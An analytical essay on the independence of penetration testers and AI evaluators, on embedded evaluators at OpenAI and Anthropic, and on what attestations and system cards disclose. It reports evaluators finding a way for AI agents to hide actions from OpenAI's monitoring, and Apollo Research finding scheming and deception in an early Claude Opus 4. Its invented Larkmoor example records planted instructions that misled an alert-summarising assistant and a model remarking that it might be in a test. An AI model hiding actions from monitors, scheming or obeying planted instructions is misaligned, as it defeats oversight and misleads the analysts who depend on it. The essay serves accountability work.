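Planted weaknesses would give a fairer comparison. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012), which proposed that whoever hires an inspector should secretly change something and see whether the inspector reports it. The pool could hide ten harmless weaknesses in a retailer's network, such as accounts that look powerful but open nothing. A tester who normally finds 70 per cent of such weaknesses would find two or fewer in less than one test in 500, assuming that finding one doesn't affect the chance of finding another. Finding only two would therefore suggest low effort or low skill,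 without showing which. Somebody would have to plant the accounts carefully and remove them afterwards, because a mistake could create a real vulnerability.

An honest report also needs a reader who will act on it. Gujarat's factories reduced their pollution because a regulator could fine them or have their electricity cut off. The retailer's acquirer normally doesn't see the tester's report, so accurate findings alone would put less pressure on the retailer than on those factories.

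Companies can more easily adopt weaker versions, such as rotation, which obliges a client to change testers every few years. Rotation brings in people with different habits and limits the friendships that can make a tester reluctant to embarrass the client. But a new tester has to learn the network. If that takes two days out of ten, yearly rotation uses up a fifth of the retailer's test. Gujarat's three-year limit hadn't prevented false reports, because the factory still picked the next auditor and could pick a lenient one. After Enron, three former heads of the US financial regulator told Congress that companies should have to rotate their auditors, but Congress didn't adopt the idea.

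Another weaker version lets the client choose the tester but has a supervisor set the conditions. Under DORA, the EU law on threat-led tests, testers need relevant expertise, a good reputation and insurance, and must either hold a certification or follow a formal code of conduct. Some firms may use their own staff with the authority's approval, but must hire outsiders for every third test. The firm still picks and pays the outside tester, but the authority follows the test as it happens. A lazy tester is therefore more likely to be caught than under PCI DSS, where approved vendors haven't always been closely supervised.

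### Who chooses an AI evaluator?

Outside testers of AI models often call themselves evaluators, because they also measure what a model can do and sometimes examine a company's safety procedures. Developers usually choose these evaluators, who face problems of both skill and incentive.

An exam can test skill only if people agree on what good work looks like. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively, and that evaluations become less accurate as systems become more complex. A certificate in AI red teaming could still show that someone knows the common attacks, but not yet that they can tell whether the alert assistant is safe.

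Governments have begun to write guidance for third-party evaluators. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises them on behalf of nine countries and the European Union, but it doesn't cover red-team testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) compares AI assessments with audits in older industries and proposes grading the assessments by how much assurance they provide. Several of the paper's many contributors work for evaluators that might carry out such audits, so they know the market but also have an interest in it.

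Money is the more familiar problem. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes a handful of small groups, mostly non-profits, with no settled way to fund them. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out that a small evaluator may come to rely on contracts from a single developer. Its staff may own shares in a developer they used to work for, or hope to work for one later.

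Koivula and Tlaie use TÜV, the German inspection system, as their model for an alternative. It began when more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, after a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865. The insurance deserves as much attention as the inspections, because an inspector who must pay for an explosion has a strong reason to find defects. AI evaluators rarely bear any of the cost when they miss something.

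The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has tried to strengthen evaluators' position by setting minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. A small non-profit that wants better terms can cite these conditions instead of asking for a favour. They work only if evaluators jointly refuse anything less, since a developer can otherwise hire whoever accepts worse terms. Capable evaluators are so few that a joint refusal is at least possible. But an evaluator who refuses loses the chance to study the model, which makes even poor terms tempting.

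Government institutes avoid part of the problem because taxpayers fund them. OpenAI says in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* that it was among the first companies to sign voluntary agreements with the American and British institutes. MediaPost's *Google, Microsoft, xAI To Send Models To U.S. Government For Security Review* reports that three more companies agreed to let the American institute check new models before release. As with Gujarat's central pool, the developer can't withhold the fee, but it can still withhold the model because the agreements are voluntary. Governments also have their own interests. The American institute focuses its checks on national security, so it may give less attention to a chatbot that harms a distressed user, and a government that wants its country's AI industry to win may not welcome bad news.

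### Outsiders inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in "embedded" evaluators, who would work inside the company with access much like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Later that month, both companies signed a White House accord that included a promise to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

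A trial at OpenAI had already shown why access matters. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher there for three weeks in July and August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitoring. Someone using only the public chatbot could hardly have found that, because the monitoring system isn't part of the public product. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses in the safeguards it was using, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes.

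OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't reveal on their own that it had done so.

Control over publication became the main dispute in the following weeks. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks, who said that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to approve new evaluators' reports while they established a working relationship. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

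Under Anthropic's distinction, a new evaluator wins the freedom to publish by making a good impression on the company it is evaluating. This gives it a reason to please the company, just as the hope of being rehired gives a penetration tester a reason to please the client. New evaluators also have the least reputation to protect them.

Anthropic's first choice also drew criticism. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the company named Accenture, whose AI business Faculty would lead the work, and said it would pay Accenture directly. The two already had a joint business group, and Accenture planned to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude, as Anthropic had announced earlier. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that nobody should evaluate a developer while doing other significant business with it. A harsh report on Claude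 could hurt Accenture's sales as well as Anthropic's, so even if Faculty's staff do honest work, readers can't easily tell.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic looks better on this point, because METR is a non-profit and doesn't sell Claude. Its team has six people with employee-level access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand, who owns a testing firm, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, said in effect that six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab. He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and noted that large banks get teams of resident examiners. He is probably right about the workload, though two researchers found serious weaknesses at OpenAI in three weeks.

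OpenAI signed its own agreements on 16 November. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out their terms:

| Evaluator | What it examines | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
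| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one run, although METR had proposed a broad survey |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Some of these terms improve on the summer trial. OpenAI may not redact a finding from Apollo's reports merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal. Zvi welcomed the agreements and thought the four evaluators were good choices, but he argued that the agreements fell well short of what Altman had promised. The engagements are short, the evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, and none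 is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

### Close enough to see, close enough to sympathise

Embedded evaluators depend heavily on employees who will talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but either way, employees now have a reason not to mention problems to an embedded evaluator, and a formal right of access won't help if they keep quiet.

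Evaluators may also come to share the company's point of view. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once they become deeply involved in a client's interests. An evaluator who eats lunch with the developers for four months may start to accept their explanations too readily. But Gujarat's auditors changed their behaviour quickly when their incentives changed, which suggests that the right payment and checks can offset at least some of this bias.

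Some of the safeguards under discussion would make evaluators more dependent on their clients. Reuters reports that developers worry evaluators will carry secrets to rivals, and that one proposal would stop a team embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The worry is reasonable, but an evaluator that can serve only one developer depends more on keeping that client. Developers could instead apply the restriction to individual researchers, so the organisation could still work for several companies.

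A pool would suit AI evaluation in some ways. Developers could pay into it in proportion to their revenue, and an administrator could pick each evaluator by lot from those with the right skills. Back-checks might be easier than in penetration testing, because if the developer keeps a copy of the exact model and the records of its behaviour, a second team can repeat a random fifth of the first team's work on identical material. The main difficulty is that there are few evaluators. If only three groups can judge whether a model is hiding its intentions, each will soon be checking the work of people it knows well and may want to work for.

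Anthropic is also discussing trials with non-profits that would use their own money, according to Tom's Guide. Such an evaluator has no fee to lose, but it still needs the developer's permission for access. A developer that refuses risks some bad publicity, while a factory in Gujarat risked closure if it refused its assigned auditor.

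## What should a test report or attestation be allowed to claim?

Most people who rely on a penetration test read a shorter version of the tester's report, and whoever writes that version can leave out a limitation that changes how far the test can be trusted. This also happens in AI. For example, a 61-page report on OpenAI's monitoring system was condensed into a broad public summary.

### Five documents from one test

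Suppose the invented retailer also handles online payments for smaller shops, so it has business customers who want proof of its security. Its test went as before. The tester spent 80 hours on 41 of the 2,000 machines, sent no fraudulent emails to staff, and got in through the old backup account, which the retailer then deleted. Five documents might mention this test:

| Document | Who writes it | Who normally sees it | What a reader learns about the test |
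|---|---|---|---|
| Full test report | The tester | The retailer's security staff and the assessor | The 41 machines, the 80 hours, the lack of emails, and the route through the backup account |
| Customer letter, often one page | The tester, at the retailer's request | Customers and likely customers | A named firm tested the payment systems in June, and the retailer has dealt with the serious findings |
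| Report on Compliance | The assessor | The retailer, and the acquirer if it asks | How the retailer set its scope, and that the assessor examined the test's method and results |
| Attestation of Compliance | The assessor and the retailer | The acquirer and business customers | The retailer meets the standard |
| SOC 2 report | An accounting firm | Customers who agree to keep it confidential | The retailer has a yearly penetration test, and the auditor saw evidence of it |

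The letter and the attestation can both omit the test's limits without anyone lying. The letter leaves out the emails because it has only one page and the retailer wants it to win business. The assessor has no reason to mention them, since the standard doesn't require them. A small shop that worries about fraudulent emails can read both documents without learning that nobody tested for them.

A SOC 2 report can run to dozens of pages and still add little evidence about the quality of a penetration test. In a Type II report, the more demanding kind, an accounting firm gives its opinion on whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. If one of those controls is a yearly penetration test, the auditor can use the tester's report and repair records to confirm that the control worked, without judging whether 80 hours of testing was enough.

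The PCI Security Standards Council included a similar case in its 2015 guidance, apparently without meaning it as a warning. A clothing retailer with three online brands limited the test to off-peak hours. The tester tested only a sample of the third brand's website, because the client believed it was a copy of the second. Everyone agreed that the test could end once the tester had extracted data from a database or gained control of a server. The tester listed eight weaknesses. Two, missing intrusion prevention at the backup site and exposure to an attack that could take the shops offline, were "serious issues for a retailer" but had nothing to do with card data, so the client didn't have to fix them to get a "clean report". It fixed the other six within 90 days.

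The Council was applying its own standard correctly, but a supplier who hears that this company has a clean report will probably not expect two serious weaknesses to still be open.

### Questions for the reader

The Council's suggested outline for a full report would at least record the test's limits. One section lists restrictions such as testing hours, and another explains why each critical system is a target. The tester also describes any problems during the test, such as automatic defences that blocked an attack. A checklist to help the client or assessor judge the result covers how the parties determined the scope, whether the tester was independent, and whether the tester tried to exploit what he found. The Council advises against turning the answers into a score, and the outline itself is only advice.

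The guidance also covers the evidence behind the report, such as screenshots, logs and raw output from tools. When the Council wrote the guidance, PCI DSS did not require testers to keep this evidence, but the Council recommended that they keep it for a time and show it on request to the client and anyone else the rules of engagement authorise. If the retailer's rules named its acquirer, the acquirer could compare a suspicious report with the tester's logs, which are much harder to invent than written findings.

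Michel, the Coalfire tester who had seen two addresses stand in for an entire cloud, wrote nine questions for anyone who receives a test report. In slightly shorter form, they are:

1. Did someone commission the test to help sell something?
2. What was the scope?
3. What did the scope leave out, and why?
4. How many hours went into the actual test, and might the system have survived only because time ran out?
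5. How skilled were the testers?
6. Which findings did the client not have to fix, and why?
7. Which types of attack did the testers not try?
8. Did they test the live system or a copy?
9. Did the system hold data, and was data moving through it, during the test?

Asking the sixth question would have revealed the clothing company's two open weaknesses. A reader could answer hardly any of the questions from the invented retailer's customer letter, though the letter's existence suggests that the answer to the first is yes.

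CREST (2023) specifies what testers must do for a penetration test to be "defensible". An accredited firm must carry out the test, and everyone who scopes, performs or signs it off must have signed a code of conduct. The report must state the exclusions, restrictions, coverage achieved and testers' qualifications, and include a timeline of the main activities. It must also give the client enough detail to reproduce each weakness, and instructions for complaining to CREST. Someone with an OSCP certificate may scope and perform the test but needs a more advanced certificate to sign it off, although CREST also lets a company officer sign.

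From a report like this, a reader could get good answers to Michel's questions about scope and skill, but only a rough answer to the one about hours, based on the timeline. The report would not necessarily show which findings the client left unfixed, because the tester usually writes it before the client has decided what to fix.

The specification does little about narrow scopes. A defensible test of a web application could cover the entire environment or a single function that checks users' permissions, provided the tester has explained the likely weaknesses to the client. CREST admits that this freedom allows "market failure to continue". CREST also uses "defensible" in a legal sense, to mean reasonable assurance that the way the test was conducted will resist a legal challenge, and it defines "assurance" as "a statement intended to inspire confidence". A test could be defensible even if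 the client's network were insecure.

### A signature that doesn't depend on the result

The person who signs off a CREST test attests that the testers followed their approved method and covered the agreed scope. If something prevented the testers from covering it, that person must say so in the sign-off. CREST says that such a test can't guarantee freedom from risk.

Similarly, the authority's attestation at the end of a European threat-led test certifies only that the bank and its testers conducted the test according to the rules. Its main purpose is to let authorities in other EU countries accept the test instead of demanding their own. It does not certify that the bank is secure, and a bank can receive one even if its testers reached every target.

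Under the European arrangement, the bank gets its attestation however badly its defences performed, which removes one reason to want a lenient tester. A PCI DSS client, by contrast, can't get a passing attestation while exploitable weaknesses remain uncorrected, and so may prefer a tester who finds none. The drawback of the European arrangement is that a customer learns very little about the bank's security from the attestation alone.

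### Corrected and retested

PCI DSS requires a retest after repairs. This is one of the standard's best features, and it gives an attestation something useful to report. The Council's guidance says that repairs and retests should happen within a reasonable period. If repairs take too long, the client may need a new test because the network will have changed. A retest report should give the dates of both tests, the original findings and the new results.

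A summary of this would fit in a customer letter. The clothing company could have written "eight found, six fixed and retested, two left open", which would show customers what a "clean report" leaves out without helping attackers.

"Fixed" can also mean only that the particular weakness the tester reported is gone. The Council and SANS both warn that one weakness is often a sign of others like it. If the invented retailer's tester returns and finds the backup account gone, he has confirmed only that one deletion, and the directory server might still hold other forgotten accounts. An honest letter would say whether the retailer looked for them.

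### Certificates with nothing behind them

Even the best template is useless if somebody makes up the contents. In March 2026 the anonymous writer DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, accused Delve, an American start-up that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and similar certificates, of doing this for hundreds of clients. The writer claimed to work for one of those clients and said that Delve had first asked for $15,000, then lowered the price to $6,000 when the client threatened to go elsewhere, and included a second certificate and a 200-hour penetration test. At that price, the testing could have cost at most $30 an hour, even if everything else was free.

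According to DeepDelver, the client could publish a web page listing its security measures before it had done any work. The page listed a penetration test, but the client only ever had a vulnerability scan. DeepDelver also alleged that Delve supplied minutes of board meetings that never happened and wrote the auditors' conclusions before they had reviewed anything.

Corporate Compliance Insights reports that, according to DeepDelver, 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical. Similarity alone proves little, because every SOC 2 report contains a lot of standard wording. Identical test results from hundreds of different companies would be harder to explain.

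Delve denies the accusations, which remain unproven. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that Delve said it does not issue compliance reports. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that Delve's founders called the posts a smear campaign based on fabricated claims and data taken out of context. Y Combinator, the investment programme that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory.

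Customers who relied on these reports had few ways to check them. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* suggests questions that are missing from Michel's list, such as what has changed since the auditor looked and whether the findings are believable. If dozens of companies all report no security incidents, a reader should at least wonder whether that is true.

In September 2025, Georgia Tech and its research corporation agreed to pay $875,000 to settle claims about a laboratory that did cyber-defence research for the US Department of Defense. The government alleged that the laboratory had failed to install, update or run anti-virus software, according to Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Tech, Justice Department Finalize Fraud Settlement* (2025). Constantine Cannon, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, adds that the defendants allegedly gave the department a campus-wide security score of 98 based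 on a "fictitious" environment, although the campus had no single IT system to score. The settlement resolved these allegations without proving them.

Two former members of Georgia Tech's own cybersecurity team had brought the case. The False Claims Act lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. The US Department of Justice says the two received $201,250, or 23 per cent. Bloomberg Government counted at least seven cybersecurity settlements under the department's campaign in 2025, totalling about $51 million. Insiders can see what the reader of a certificate can't, so paying them to speak up is a sensible remedy. But the Act covers only false claims on the government's money. If a supplier deceives the invented retailer with an empty certificate, the Act offers the supplier's staff no reward for reporting it.

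Another remedy is to check the people who sign. SOC 2 comes from the AICPA, the American accountants' body, which uses peer reviewers to inspect accounting firms' work. It has told them to look for risks in SOC 2 engagements as their number grows, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. Michel, an Air Force veteran, describes a stricter system for the people who calibrate the US Air Force's measuring equipment. Quality assessors independently verify 5 per cent of their work. A laboratory that does badly loses its certification, and its past work is audited again after its staff retrain. If an auditor of security controls was found signing reports unread, the same rule would require a new review of every certificate that auditor had ever signed.

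### What system cards tell a reader

The nearest equivalent of a customer letter in AI is a system card, and some system cards contain far more than a letter would. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 distinguishes tests in a research environment from tests of the safeguards and of the finished product. It also reports more than 9,000 hours of work by over 400 outside testers and experts, which partly answers Michel's question about hours. That averages about 22 hours per person, but the total doesn't show how long anyone spent on a particular danger.

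Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, includes a finding that few penetration testing clients would put in an attestation letter. Apollo Research tested an early version of the model and found so much scheming and deception that it advised against releasing that version, even inside the company. Anthropic blamed the result mainly on the early version's willingness to follow harmful instructions from whoever set it up, and said it had since dealt with this. It also disclosed that it had not asked Apollo to repeat the tests on the final model, partly because it considered the test scenarios artificial.

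In PCI DSS terms, the tester reported a serious weakness, the client said it had fixed the problem, and the tester did not return to check. Readers know this only because Anthropic told them. They can also see that the tested version wasn't the one on sale.

Developers don't all use the same headings in their system cards, so when a card doesn't mention, say, the testers' access to the model's reasoning, a reader can't tell whether the testers had none or the developer left it out. The Bank of England's *STAR-FS Penetration Test Report Specification* (2024), written for its scheme of simulated attacks on financial firms, includes a template, partly to make the reports more alike. A fixed template for system cards would make a blank entry obvious.

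A company's advertising can matter as much as its card. On 23 November 2026 the attorneys general of Oregon and Virginia announced lawsuits against SpaceX and the companies behind the chatbot Grok. The states allege that the companies told users their products were safe and their safeguards effective, while Grok produced sexualised images of children and of adults who hadn't consented (Robinson, 2026, *Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX over what Grok's makers said about safety*). Virginia's only claim is about misrepresentation and concealment. If such claims succeed, a developer could be liable for exaggerating its product's safety even where no law requires it to test anything. A precise attestation would then protect an honest developer and make a dishonest one easier to sue.

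### Grading the audit

Miles Brundage, Noemi Dreksler and their colleagues propose four assurance levels for audits of frontier AI companies. At the first level, which is close to the best current practice, auditors examine particular systems with limited time and access. At the second, they see more of the company's private information and rely less on its own statements. Brundage and colleagues suggest this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The fourth would involve continuous checks that work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors, which might be enough to support a treaty between countries that don't trust each other.

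The levels would help a reader distinguish a three-week audit of a chatbot from a year-long audit inside the company. But they grade the audit, and buyers will be tempted to read them as grades for the model, like the stars in a car's crash-test rating. A model could perform terribly in a fourth-level audit. Reports should therefore state the level beside the findings, and a developer should not be able to advertise one without the other.

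Someone also has to insist on a particular level. The White House accord's promise of independent evaluation is voluntary. California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct, which would help a customer who had never heard of the firm that signed an attestation. Neither the promise nor the register sets how much auditors must see before they sign.

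The Journal of Accountancy reports that the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company are piloting an assurance certification for AI systems and agents, and expect to launch it fully in early 2027. An insurer that has to pay when a certified system fails would have the same reason as Germany's boiler inspectors to want strict tests. If the company only collects a fee for the certificate, it will be tempted to make the tests lenient, as other certifiers are.

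### A one-page attestation

Suppose a developer, Larkmoor, hires a tester, Fenwright, to attack the assistant that summarises security alerts (both names are invented). The attestation below would fit on a page. "Adapted" marks a line that penetration testers already use in some form but that needs more detail for AI.

| Line | Entry | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Dates and effort | 7 to 25 September 2026, two testers, 240 hours. Retest 12 to 14 October, 48 hours | Penetration testing |
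| Choice and payment | Larkmoor chose and paid Fenwright. Last year Fenwright earned 6 per cent of its income from Larkmoor | New |
| Version | Heron 3 model of 2 September, standing instructions version 14. Retest on the retrained model of 9 October | Adapted |
| Tools and data | The assistant can read suppliers' documents and recommend changes to an alert's priority | Adapted |
| Safeguards | Filters off for 100 hours and on for 140. Human approval required throughout | Adapted |
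| Access | Testers saw the model's written reasoning, but not its weights or training data | New |
| Left out | Images, languages other than English, and whether analysts would approve a misleading request. Larkmoor excluded all three for lack of time | Penetration testing |
| Main finding | With filters on, a planted instruction made the assistant recommend downgrading a serious alert in 33 of 300 tries | Adapted |
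| Retest | With filters on, 0 of 300 tries succeeded with the original wordings and 12 of 300 with new wordings | Adapted |
| Still open | The same weakness. No alert changed without an analyst's approval | Penetration testing |
| Signs of recognition | In 9 of the first 300 tries, the model wrote that it might be in a test | New |
| Redactions | Larkmoor removed two passages containing attack wordings. Fenwright agrees that this doesn't affect its conclusions | New |
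| Expiry | When the model, tools or data sources change, and on 31 March 2027 at the latest | Adapted |
| What Fenwright attests | It followed its stated method and covered the scope above. It does not certify that the assistant is safe | Penetration testing |

Larkmoor would most like to edit the retest line. Larkmoor retrained the model on the wordings from the first test, so it could truthfully advertise that an independent firm had repeated the attack 300 times without success. That claim would leave out the 12 successes with new wordings, which give a much better idea of what an attacker could do. Fenwright's contract should therefore let Larkmoor publish the page only in full. Fenwright should also give the attestation a reference number that customers can look up on its website. CREST already recommends a unique reference for each test, although mainly so that it can handle complaints.

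This page has weaknesses too. A developer can choose a tester who writes generous entries, and most customers won't know whether 240 hours is a lot. But a knowledgeable customer could use it to answer most of Michel's questions, and a regulator would have specific statements to check.

### When nothing can be patched

The retailer closed the route through its backup account by deleting the account. Larkmoor's retraining only lowered the attack's success rate, from 11 per cent to 4 per cent. Before the retraining, an attacker who planted 20 documents, each with a newly worded instruction, had a 90 per cent chance of getting at least one recommendation to downgrade an alert. That chance is now 56 per cent, or 98 per cent with 100 documents. The retraining was worth doing, but calling the weakness "corrected" would be misleading.

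An attestation could say whether each weakness was removed, contained, reduced or accepted. A weakness is "removed" if the route no longer exists, as with the backup account. It is "contained" if the model can still misbehave but something outside it prevents the harm, and the tester has attacked that barrier too. It is "reduced" if it still happens but less often, and the reader then needs the rates before and after. It is "accepted" if the developer has decided to leave it in place, and the attestation should then say who decided and why. Larkmoor's weakness is reduced but not yet fully contained, because nobody tested whether a tired analyst would approve the downgrade.

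If a chatbot says harmful things to a distressed user, its developer can rarely call the problem "contained". The developer will usually have to choose between "reduced" and "accepted", and should say which.

Someone must also set the highest acceptable rate, preferably before the test. Otherwise Larkmoor can look at its 4 per cent and declare it acceptable. With a limit of 1 per cent, the assistant would have failed its retest. The 4 per cent is also uncertain, because 12 successes in 300 tries are consistent with a true rate of about 2 to 7 per cent.

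### Publishing a weakness that remains open

Security researchers often give a company a fixed period, commonly 90 days, to fix a flaw before they publish it. The deadline pressures the company to fix the flaw, and most users should have a patch by the time attackers read the details. If no patch is possible, publishing on day 90 gives attackers a working method, but waiting for a fix could mean never publishing.

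The attestation avoids part of the problem by disclosing the weakness without explaining how to exploit it. Customers learn that planted documents can mislead the assistant, how often this worked, and that human approval is the main protection. They can then decide to keep the approval step or stop giving the assistant suppliers' documents. They don't need the 12 successful wordings, but Larkmoor and any second tester who repeats the work do.

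Even from a summary, an attacker can learn that planted documents are worth trying. For this assistant the risk is small, because attackers already know the technique. It would be larger if a tester had found that a model could help with a particular step in making a biological weapon. The public version might then state only that a serious finding about weapons remains open, and a government institute with cleared staff could read the rest.

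Developers can misuse this argument, since almost any embarrassing result could in theory help somebody do harm. The redactions line makes that harder. If Larkmoor removed the success rate and claimed safety as the reason, Fenwright could refuse to state that its conclusions were unaffected, and customers would see that the statement was missing.
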